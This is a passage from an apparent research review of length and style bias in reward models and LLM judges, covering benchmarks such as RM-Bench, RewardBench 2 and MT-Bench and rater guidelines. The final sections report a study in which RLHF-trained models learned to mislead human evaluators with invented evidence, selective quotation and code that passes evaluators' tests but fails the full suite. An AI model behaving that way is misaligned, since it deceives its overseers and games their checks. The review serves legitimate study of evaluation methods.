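Zheng and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, so their results show whether accuracy rises as length bias falls. CoLD's corrected score for a step is $(r-c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\text{len}$, where $r$ is the reward model's own score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ comes from the second network, which learned to track length. Multiplying by $\sigma(b)$ makes length count differently for good and bad steps. For example, $c$ could be 1.1, a value that worked well for all three models, with $\sigma(b)$ equal to 0.3 for a short step and 0.6 for a long one.

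| Step | Short version | Long version | Cost of the extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably right, $r = 0.9$ | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Probably wrong, $r = 0.2$ | −0.27 | −0.54 | 0.27 |

Extra length lowers the doubtful step's score by more than four times as much as the sound step's, and the long sound step still outranks the short doubtful one. This is a sensible way to discourage padding without punishing a long but valid argument. But it depends on $c$ being larger than $r$. With $c = 0.7$, which worked best for MetaMath's solutions, the adjustment changes sign for steps scored above 0.7, so a higher $\sigma(b)$ raises their scores.

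Removing the random noise from the second network's input lowered accuracy on the solutions from Llama-3-70B from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. The noise only approximates the intended input, which is a step of the same length with its content removed.

The test set was built to expose length bias. Of the 16 solutions to each problem, eight were originals and eight were longer copies, made by repeating each step or having a language model reword it at greater length. In a manual check of 300 sentence pairs, 95.3% of the longer versions kept the original meaning. A reward model that scores longer text higher could therefore pick a wrong solution because of the added padding. Correction shortens the chosen solutions partly by selecting originals over their padded copies, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary sets of solutions.

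Accuracy rose as the selected solutions became shorter, but only up to a point. The table gives average results over both problem sets for solutions from Llama-3-70B.

| Correction | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| CoLD without the length penalty | 60.7% | 366 |
| CoLD, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 61.5% | 258 |
| CoLD, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 60.6% | 222 |
| CoLD, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 56.8% | 202 |
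| CoLD, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 53.7% | 200 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came before the length penalty was added. A small penalty then shortened the selected solutions by another 108 tokens and raised accuracy by less than a point. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and above, the solutions were shorter still, but accuracy was lower than with no correction, and the setting with the shortest solutions had the lowest accuracy in the table.

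The benefit also varied between sets of solutions. When MetaMath-Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, the selected MATH500 solutions shrank from 555 tokens to 376, but accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 37.2%. MATH500 accuracy rose more with solutions from two much stronger models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

A developer can also attach the second network and the length penalty to an existing step-scoring model without retraining it. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three such models on solutions from each of the three original writers. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.2 points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, EurusPRM with MetaMath's solutions, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 53.4%, although the selected solutions were about 30% shorter.

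Zheng and colleagues used a CoLD-corrected reward to select from existing solutions and also to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The trained model's answers to MATH500 were shorter and more accurate than those of the same model trained with the uncorrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls for this kind of evidence, although this result comes from only one starting model.

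## Debiased reward models tested on answers known to be right or wrong

Researchers evaluated most debiased reward models other than CoLD by their agreement with human judgments or by win rates, not on answers known to be right or wrong. Three public benchmarks contain such answers. One of them, RM-Bench, also varies style separately from correctness, so researchers can use it to tell whether a reward model recognises right answers or has only stopped favouring long ones.

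### Setting style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from about 1,300 prompts. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both a right answer and a wrong one, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger chatbot. For general questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a right answer, and people verified both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or unit tests to sort right from wrong. A fourth group of prompts tests safety, where the right answer is sometimes a refusal.

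Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answers say that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong ones say entanglement. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons:

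| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Number the styles from 1 (concise) to 3 (Markdown), and let $a_{ij}$ be the share of prompts on which the right answer in style $i$ outscores the wrong answer in style $j$. Then

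$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}$$

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on easy, normal and hard pairs. One that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy pairs, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

In another version of the cat example, one reward model scored a right answer 4.48 and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. When the wrong sentence had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score was 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

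Right and wrong answers in the same style can still differ in length. On general questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a reward model that favours longer answers will lean slightly towards the wrong answer even in the normal comparisons. In mathematics, the lengths are almost identical.

### Results from 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these five:

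| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Anthropic dialogue data | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it scored 46.6% on hard pairs, which is worse than chance (50%). The safety prompts raise that score, because a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. On general questions, mathematics and code, its accuracy on hard pairs averaged 31%.

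The two Tülu models were each trained on 60,000 examples and differ only in their training data. The one trained on Arena votes from 2023 did little better than chance when the two answers matched in style, and picked the right answer in fewer than one in six hard pairs. It resembles the rater in the first worked example who can't tell right answers from wrong ones but prefers longer answers, so a length correction could do little to improve its accuracy.

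High accuracy on hard pairs can also be a sign of bias. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it favoured plainer answers. A successful correction should raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy until both are close to normal accuracy, so a fall in easy accuracy is not in itself a failure. A fall in normal accuracy is more worrying, because the answers in those pairs match in style and there was no advantage to remove.

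Nemotron gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, much as ODIN separates quality from length. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted both scores and found that the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily, and separating quality from length doesn't help much if the quality score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

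### RewardBench 2

Reward models have improved since then. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the same Skywork model scored 73.1% and a newer Skywork model of the same size scored 84.1%, the highest in the paper. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them real requests that earlier benchmarks had not used. In all but one subset, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

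The newer Skywork model scored 84.6% on factual questions and 77.6% on mathematics, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics. The factual labels are less independent than a proof or a test, because they come from two language models that had to agree. Malik and colleagues spot-checked those labels and verified every mathematics example by hand.

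RewardBench 2 doesn't vary style, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from less style bias. *One Bias After Another* sets the target that length should make no difference among equally correct answers, and RewardBench 2's Ties subset comes close to testing this. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Adding a paragraph-long version of each answer would test the target directly.

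Researchers were still using both benchmarks in 2026. *AdaJudge* (2026) evaluates reward models on RM-Bench, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) evaluates LLM judges on RewardBench 2 without its Ties subset.

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model works in practice. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests, most of which have checkable answers. The models' performance on those tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

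The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training with PPO. Reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good chatbots, as long as they came from the same model lineage as the chatbot and their training prompts were similar. Without that match, even a high-scoring reward model often failed to improve the chatbot. A correction that adds a few points on a benchmark may therefore help select answers without improving a chatbot trained with PPO.

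The evidence that RM-Bench predicts training results is weak. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with results on mathematics, code and safety tests after PPO, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. Those p-values imply 12 data points, probably from four reward models on three kinds of task, and the points are not independent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats every reward error as harmful, although errors vary in how they affect training. For example, an error on answers that the chatbot almost never writes should matter little.

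### Agreement with votes and with verified answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored reward models separately on agreement with human votes and on recognizing correct answers. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes and 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each of the 2,555 prompts has 32 answers from a single chatbot, and an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. The chatbots made these mistakes on their own, whereas RM-Bench's errors were planted.

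They then used nine of the reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model labelled the answer it scored highest as preferred and another as rejected. Each copy was trained with DPO on one reward model's pairs. Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178.

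| Reward model | Agrees with votes | Picks the verified answer | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
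| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| Length only | 59.8% | 46% | – |

OffsetBias, a reward model trained on debiased data, agreed with votes slightly less often than a baseline that scores answers by length alone. But it picked the verified answer in 64% of pairs, compared with 46% for the baseline.

The baseline's accuracy also shows that the right answer was the longer one in roughly 31% of pairs in coding and 48–52% in the other four tests. All five figures are below the break-even point of about 61% in the first worked example, so removing a preference for length should help on every test, and most in coding.

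OffsetBias only partly fits this pattern. It had the highest coding accuracy of any reward model or LLM judge in the comparison, at 74%. It averaged 62% on the other four tests, below every other reward model in the table except Skywork Gemma, though mostly by small margins. Its lead over most of them in overall correctness therefore comes entirely from coding.

Agreement with votes predicted the Arena scores better than correctness did, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit these weaknesses during training. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots was almost unrelated to the Arena scores.

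It is uncertain whether agreement with votes predicts Arena scores better than correctness does. The rounded figures in the table give correlations of about 0.71 for agreement with votes and 0.60 for correctness, and with nine reward models that difference could easily be chance. Arena scores are also made from votes, which favours the vote-based measure. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled Arena scores, the correlation fell slightly for agreement with votes and stayed the same for correctness. They did not measure whether the trained chatbots gave more right answers.

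### Accuracy before and after correction

The most informative comparison is between RM-Bench's results for OffsetBias and for FsfairX, an ordinary reward model that also uses Llama 3. It covers every combination of style and correctness, but it isn't controlled, because the two models' training may differ in ways other than debiasing.

Zhao and colleagues compared three corrections under the same training conditions. Their labels record what people preferred, so "right" in their rows of the table means only "preferred", and the only cue is length. Their figures are averages for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The rows for mathematics solutions average the accuracy of selections from the three chatbots in the CoLD comparison.

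| Correction | Checked against | Cue favours the right answer | Cue favours the wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased data (FsfairX to OffsetBias) | Verified facts | 93.3% to 94.0% | 18.6% to 39.3% | 61.3% to 71.3% |
| Debiased data (FsfairX to OffsetBias) | Known mathematics answers | 82.7% to 73.1% | 41.8% to 48.3% | 63.2% to 61.9% |
| Length penalty | People's choices | 80.8% to 79.6% | 52.3% to 55.4% | 68.3% to 68.9% |
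| ODIN | People's choices | 80.8% to 77.7% | 52.3% to 58.1% | 68.3% to 68.9% |
| Bias Fitting | People's choices | 80.8% to 71.3% | 52.3% to 66.0% | 68.3% to 68.5% |
| Length penalty | Mathematics solutions | – | – | 50.3% to 50.4% |
| Product of experts | Mathematics solutions | – | – | 50.3% to 49.8% |
| Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation | Mathematics solutions | – | – | 50.3% to 47.4% |
| Post-hoc calibration | Mathematics solutions | – | – | 50.3% to 44.2% |
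| CoLD | Mathematics solutions | – | – | 50.3% to 52.2% |
| RRM | RewardBench reasoning | – | – | 94.6% to 90.6% |
| Rewritten pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Correctness not measured in the original study | – | – | – |
| Length term in DPO (Park and colleagues) | Correctness not measured in the original study | – | – | – |

Accuracy rose in the hard case in every row that separates the cases, and it fell in the easy case in all but one. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common each case is. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the cue favours the right answer, a correction raises accuracy when

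$$(1-p)\times\text{gain in the hard case} > p\times\text{loss in the easy case}$$

On general questions, OffsetBias did at least as well as FsfairX in every case. When the styles matched, its accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 72.1% for FsfairX, so it seems to be better at spotting factual errors as well as less biased.

In mathematics, OffsetBias scored 6.5 points higher than FsfairX on hard pairs but 9.6 points lower on easy ones, and about a point lower when the answers' styles matched. It would do better than FsfairX only if the right answer had the more elaborate style in fewer than about 40% of pairs. RM-Bench has equal numbers of easy and hard pairs by design, so its overall accuracy can't represent uses where the right answer is usually the more elaborate one.

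The same calculation explains why Bias Fitting changed overall agreement so little. The method would leave agreement unchanged if people preferred the longer answer in about 59% of pairs, and they preferred it in 58% of the pairs in that test set.

Zhao and colleagues also ran IFEval, where software checks whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions. With Gemma, Bias Fitting raised the trained chatbot's score from 18.0% to 19.6%, similar to the gain with Qwen. ODIN raised the score by 1.2 points with Qwen and lowered it by 0.2 points with Gemma. These changes are small, but they don't depend on a judge's preference for length.

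On the mathematics solutions, only CoLD, which had correctness labels to learn from, improved accuracy by more than a fraction of a point.

### Questions without an answer key

These tests mostly cover mathematics, code and short factual questions. Even in these areas, RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model could do well on it and still favour confident or flattering answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code alone to code with an explanation, a bias their benchmark doesn't measure.

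RM-Bench also treats a concise summary as no less correct than the detailed answer it came from. That is reasonable for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, but a summary of advice about a medicine might leave out a dangerous drug interaction. A reward model would then be right to prefer the detailed version, but the benchmark could count that preference as bias.

Health and legal questions often have no single right answer. Two lawyers can give different but sound advice, and an answer that contains only true statements can still do harm by leaving something out. A test in these fields needs experts to decide which errors and omissions are serious.

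*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses length-adjusted medical scores to evaluate chatbots, but graded answers like these could also test reward models. The most useful tests would pair a short, safe answer with a long one that contains a serious error, and a long, complete answer with a short one that omits something essential. A debiased reward model should choose the shorter answer in the first case and the longer one in the second.

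RM-Bench's procedure for general questions could supply some of these pairs. A doctor or lawyer would insert an error into a correct answer, then confirm that the concise version still contained everything the person needed. Expert grades alone would not be enough if length and quality were as closely linked as in *JudgmentBench*, because a reward model could match the experts' grades by scoring length alone.

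## Instructions and rating forms for human raters and LLM judges

Regression, reward-model training and score calibration all start from existing ratings. A developer can also change how people or LLM judges rate, for instance by telling them to disregard length or to score correctness separately. Both changes are easy to make, but neither helps raters work out which answer is right if they can't already tell.

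### What written guidelines ask of raters

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes an excerpt from their instructions. For most tasks, labellers had to rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. Outside high-stakes domains, they could prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless.

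When the question is whether 91 is prime, this rule favours the short, correct reply, however pleasant the long one is. But a rater who doesn't know that 91 is 7 times 13 may judge both answers truthful and choose the one that seems more helpful.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes more detailed guidelines, which about 1,000 raters used to build Nvidia's dataset of the same name. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language and verbosity. They judged verbosity relative to the request, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. The verbosity score doesn't measure quality, because rich detail and empty repetition both count as verbose, and a wrong answer can count as succinct.

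The correctness score covers missing information as well as errors, so a longer answer can legitimately earn a higher score. Raters marked themselves as unsure if they couldn't verify a key claim. If a task needed internet access, they had to rate a refusal for lack of access above an answer with made-up facts.

Wang and colleagues clarified these guidelines during the project, and agreement between raters rose from 0.47 to 0.72 for correctness and from 0.34 to 0.54 for verbosity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clearer wording doesn't explain the whole increase, because the team also removed unreliable raters. When more than three people had rated an answer, it kept the three who agreed most, which automatically raises agreement. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are correct.

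The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that verbosity influenced raters less. However, the answers also came from stronger models and were three times as long on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

### Rating accuracy on its own

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether raters penalise factual errors more than brevity or clumsy language. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained invented names, wrong numbers or false advice, and some imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Each type of answer came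 in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

Four groups of judges compared the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude 1. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
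| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the longer answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to a 58% win rate for the longer answers. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, but their ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. With about 33 comparisons for each type of answer, the experts' ratings each have a standard error of roughly 60 points.

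GPT-4 rated short correct answers above answers with major errors but below answers with several minor errors. It penalized grammar mistakes so heavily that it rated correct answers containing them below answers with major factual errors.

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-4's preference for longer answers by listing level of detail alongside accuracy among the criteria. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes identified factual errors in its explanations and still ranked the flawed answer above a short correct one. In those cases it gave the errors too little weight, which a better rating form can fix.

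Wu and Aji then asked for separate comparisons of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved GPT-4's judgments considerably. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated short correct answers at 1158 and longer ones with several minor errors at 993, reversing the order in its overall ratings. It also rated correct answers with poor grammar at 1018 and answers with major factual errors at 794.

GPT-4 still rated shorter answers as less accurate than longer ones with the same number of errors. Some of this difference is reasonable, since three errors affect a larger share of a 50-word answer than of a 100-word one. That would also explain why the gap was 136 points for answers with several minor errors but only 42 for correct answers.

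Crowd workers did no better with the new form. When rating accuracy alone, they gave short answers with several major errors a score of 955 and short correct ones 963. Although the form had a separate rating for accuracy, the workers apparently didn't know the facts or check them. In the version published in 2025, Wu and Aji again report no significant improvement in crowd-sourced evaluations.

### Turning separate scores into one

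A developer who collects separate scores usually has to combine them again to choose between answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes, then took a weighted sum. For their 70-billion-parameter model, the sum was

$$\text{score} = 0.65\,H + 0.80\,C + 0.45\,K + 0.55\,X - 0.40\,V$$

where $H$ is helpfulness, $C$ correctness, $K$ coherence, $X$ complexity and $V$ verbosity. One example in the guidelines asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The table applies the weights to the sample ratings for two answers.

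| Attribute | Weight | "No" | Full sentence saying there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4, adds 2.60 | 3, adds 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4, adds 3.20 | 4, adds 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4, adds 1.80 | 4, adds 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0, adds nothing | 1, adds 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0, costs nothing | 2, costs 0.80 |
| **Score** | | **7.60** | **6.70** |

Both answers are correct, and the shorter one scores 0.90 higher. The verbosity weight alone puts it 0.80 ahead, but the complexity weight reduces its lead by 0.55 because the longer answer, a full sentence, uses slightly more complex language.

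Because the verbosity weight is fixed, it can also outweigh correctness. Suppose a long answer scores 4 for both correctness and verbosity, and a short one scores 3 for correctness and 0 for verbosity, with the other attributes equal. The short answer then scores 0.80 higher overall. A correctness score of 3 can mean that the answer leaves out a small amount of information, which in medicine might be the warning about a drug interaction.

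Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench, so the model's high score there isn't independent evidence for penalising verbosity. They left verbosity and complexity out of the reward when they trained chatbots with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO. On TruthfulQA, PPO lowered the chatbot's score from 0.60 to 0.56, while DPO on the helpfulness ratings raised it to 0.63.

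Separate scales also help less if raters don't score them independently. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy matters more once nearly all answers are coherent. But raters may also have given higher correctness scores to answers they liked, as the LLM judges in Feuer and colleagues' experiment may have done.

The larger Nemotron reward model was trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. On RM-Bench, its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts. HelpSteer2 excluded coding prompts because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them, which may partly explain the weak results in coding but can't explain those in mathematics.

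### Telling an LLM judge to ignore length

An LLM judge can receive the same kinds of instructions in its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and a judge prompt with an instruction not to let length influence the verdict.

They also tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude 1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three correctly declared a tie between identical answers.

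Assuming the test used the standard prompt, the instruction didn't protect the two weaker judges. GPT-4 may have resisted because it followed the instruction or because it was better at recognising repetition. Running the test without the instruction would distinguish between these explanations.

Repetition is easier to spot than a weak argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models argue for competing answers and a judge decides between them. When the debaters were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4 Turbo rated the longer ones higher, even when the shorter ones were more truthful.

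Human raters may share LLM judges' preference for longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) finds that answer length in the MT-Bench data correlates strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and the human annotators. But better models may write longer answers, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias.

### Better procedures for LLM judges

*Judging the Judges* compares nine strategies for improving LLM judges, two of which appear in the table below. In the first, the judge analyses the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The combined strategy adds scoring on five criteria, runs the prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts the result as a tie if the verdicts differ.

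The paper tests them on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human votes and on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. LLMBar comes closer to measuring correctness because its labels don't depend on which answer a voter liked.

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench votes: basic, step by step, combined | Accuracy on LLMBar: basic, step by step, combined |
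|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 66.2%, 65.5% | 83.5%, 83.5%, 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 65.2%, 69.5% | 74.0%, 87.0%, 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 65.4%, 65.7% | 73.4%, 76.4%, 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0%, 66.0%, 69.5% | 66.5%, 70.5%, 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 65.5%, 71.0% | 80.0%, 83.0%, 81.0% |

The combined strategy brought four of the five judges closer to the human votes on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance. But it lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar, including Llama's by 13 points. The strategy's rule for ties probably explains much of this. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so declaring more ties can improve agreement with them, whereas a tie is always a mistake on LLMBar, where every pair has a winner.

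Step-by-step analysis raised the judges' average accuracy on LLMBar from 75% to 80%, but it didn't reduce their preference for longer answers. The paper measures this length bias on its 50 pairs with added filler, as the share of pairs in which a judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. The average bias rose from 0.18 with the basic prompt to 0.30 with step-by-step analysis. The change for any one judge is uncertain with so few pairs, but none of the five shifted towards shorter answers.

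Scoring five criteria in a single prompt did little on its own. Agreement with the votes changed by between −1 and +2 points, and Llama's accuracy on LLMBar fell by 8 points. GPT-4 did improve in Wu and Aji's experiment, but the procedure was different. Wu and Aji asked about accuracy in a separate query and used that verdict directly. In *Judging the Judges*, the model scored accuracy along with four other criteria, then gave an overall verdict that didn't have to follow from the scores.

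### Formatting and the human check

The judges' strongest bias was towards formatting. Given the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Step-by-step analysis reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

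Markdown may simply be easier to read, so the paper also tests human preferences. Its author and a volunteer each went through 30 pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges.

This is weak evidence about people in general. Even if all 60 human choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 44% to 69%. The judge at 97% clearly differs from these two annotators, but the one at 73% may not. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. A third volunteer chose the first response every time, and the author excluded those answers.

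The paper recommends either removing formatting differences before judging or telling judges to ignore them. But the strategies it describes don't include such an instruction, so the results don't show whether one would work. Removing the formatting seems safer because it doesn't rely on the judge to comply, though it can make tables or code harder to follow.

### When evaluators look only for correctness

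In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators only whether an output was correct, and paid them more for being right. This goes further than telling raters to ignore length because it removes any doubt about whether style should count. The remaining mistakes therefore come from failing to recognise wrong answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

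| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments by people without a time limit | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

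The change occurred because the models had become better at hiding errors. After training, they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that often passed every test an evaluator ran but failed the full set. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

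Telling raters to ignore length or tone wouldn't have helped them spot an invented statistic. When Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The study used 7-billion-parameter models on two kinds of task, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. It didn't test other time limits or evaluators with different levels of skill, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

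### Giving raters a way to check

For the rater in the first worked example, who gives correctness and length equal weight, a way to check answers could help more than an instruction to ignore length. An instruction that works perfectly reduces the weight on length from 1 to 0. A reference answer or a reliable source should instead increase the weight on correctness. The table uses an increase from 1 to 3, chosen only for illustration.

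| Rater | Picks the right answer if it is longer in 50% of pairs | Picks the right answer if it is longer in 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 69% | 80% |
| Ignores length completely | 73% | 73% |
| Can check the content, still likes length | 93% | 96% |
| Can check the content and ignores length | 95% | 95% |

Once raters can check the content, their remaining preference for length makes little difference.

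*Reference answers* have the most direct evidence, although the test is small. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the MT-Bench prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to six, and a reference solution reduced it to three. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the wrong solutions it was shown misled it.

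A wrong reference answer can be worse than none, because it gives the judge a reason to reject a correct answer. MT-Bench's references for mathematics, coding and reasoning came from GPT-4 itself, and when Wang and colleagues checked 30 of them, 13 were wrong. They replaced them with answers from a newer model, which they verified by hand.

*Sources* help only if raters have time to use them. The reading evaluators had the whole passage, but at 250 words a minute it would take about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as they had. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look claims up online, but they still missed most of the errors the researchers found in assertive answers. A source with the relevant lines marked would be faster to use, provided the chatbot doesn't pick the lines, because Wen and colleagues' trained models quoted selectively from the passage to defend wrong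 answers.

*More time* probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, which suggests that careful readers can usually settle these questions. But the reward in the table's first row also came from people without a time limit, and the model trained on it learned to mislead. So giving the original raters plenty of time doesn't protect people who later judge the trained model in a hurry.

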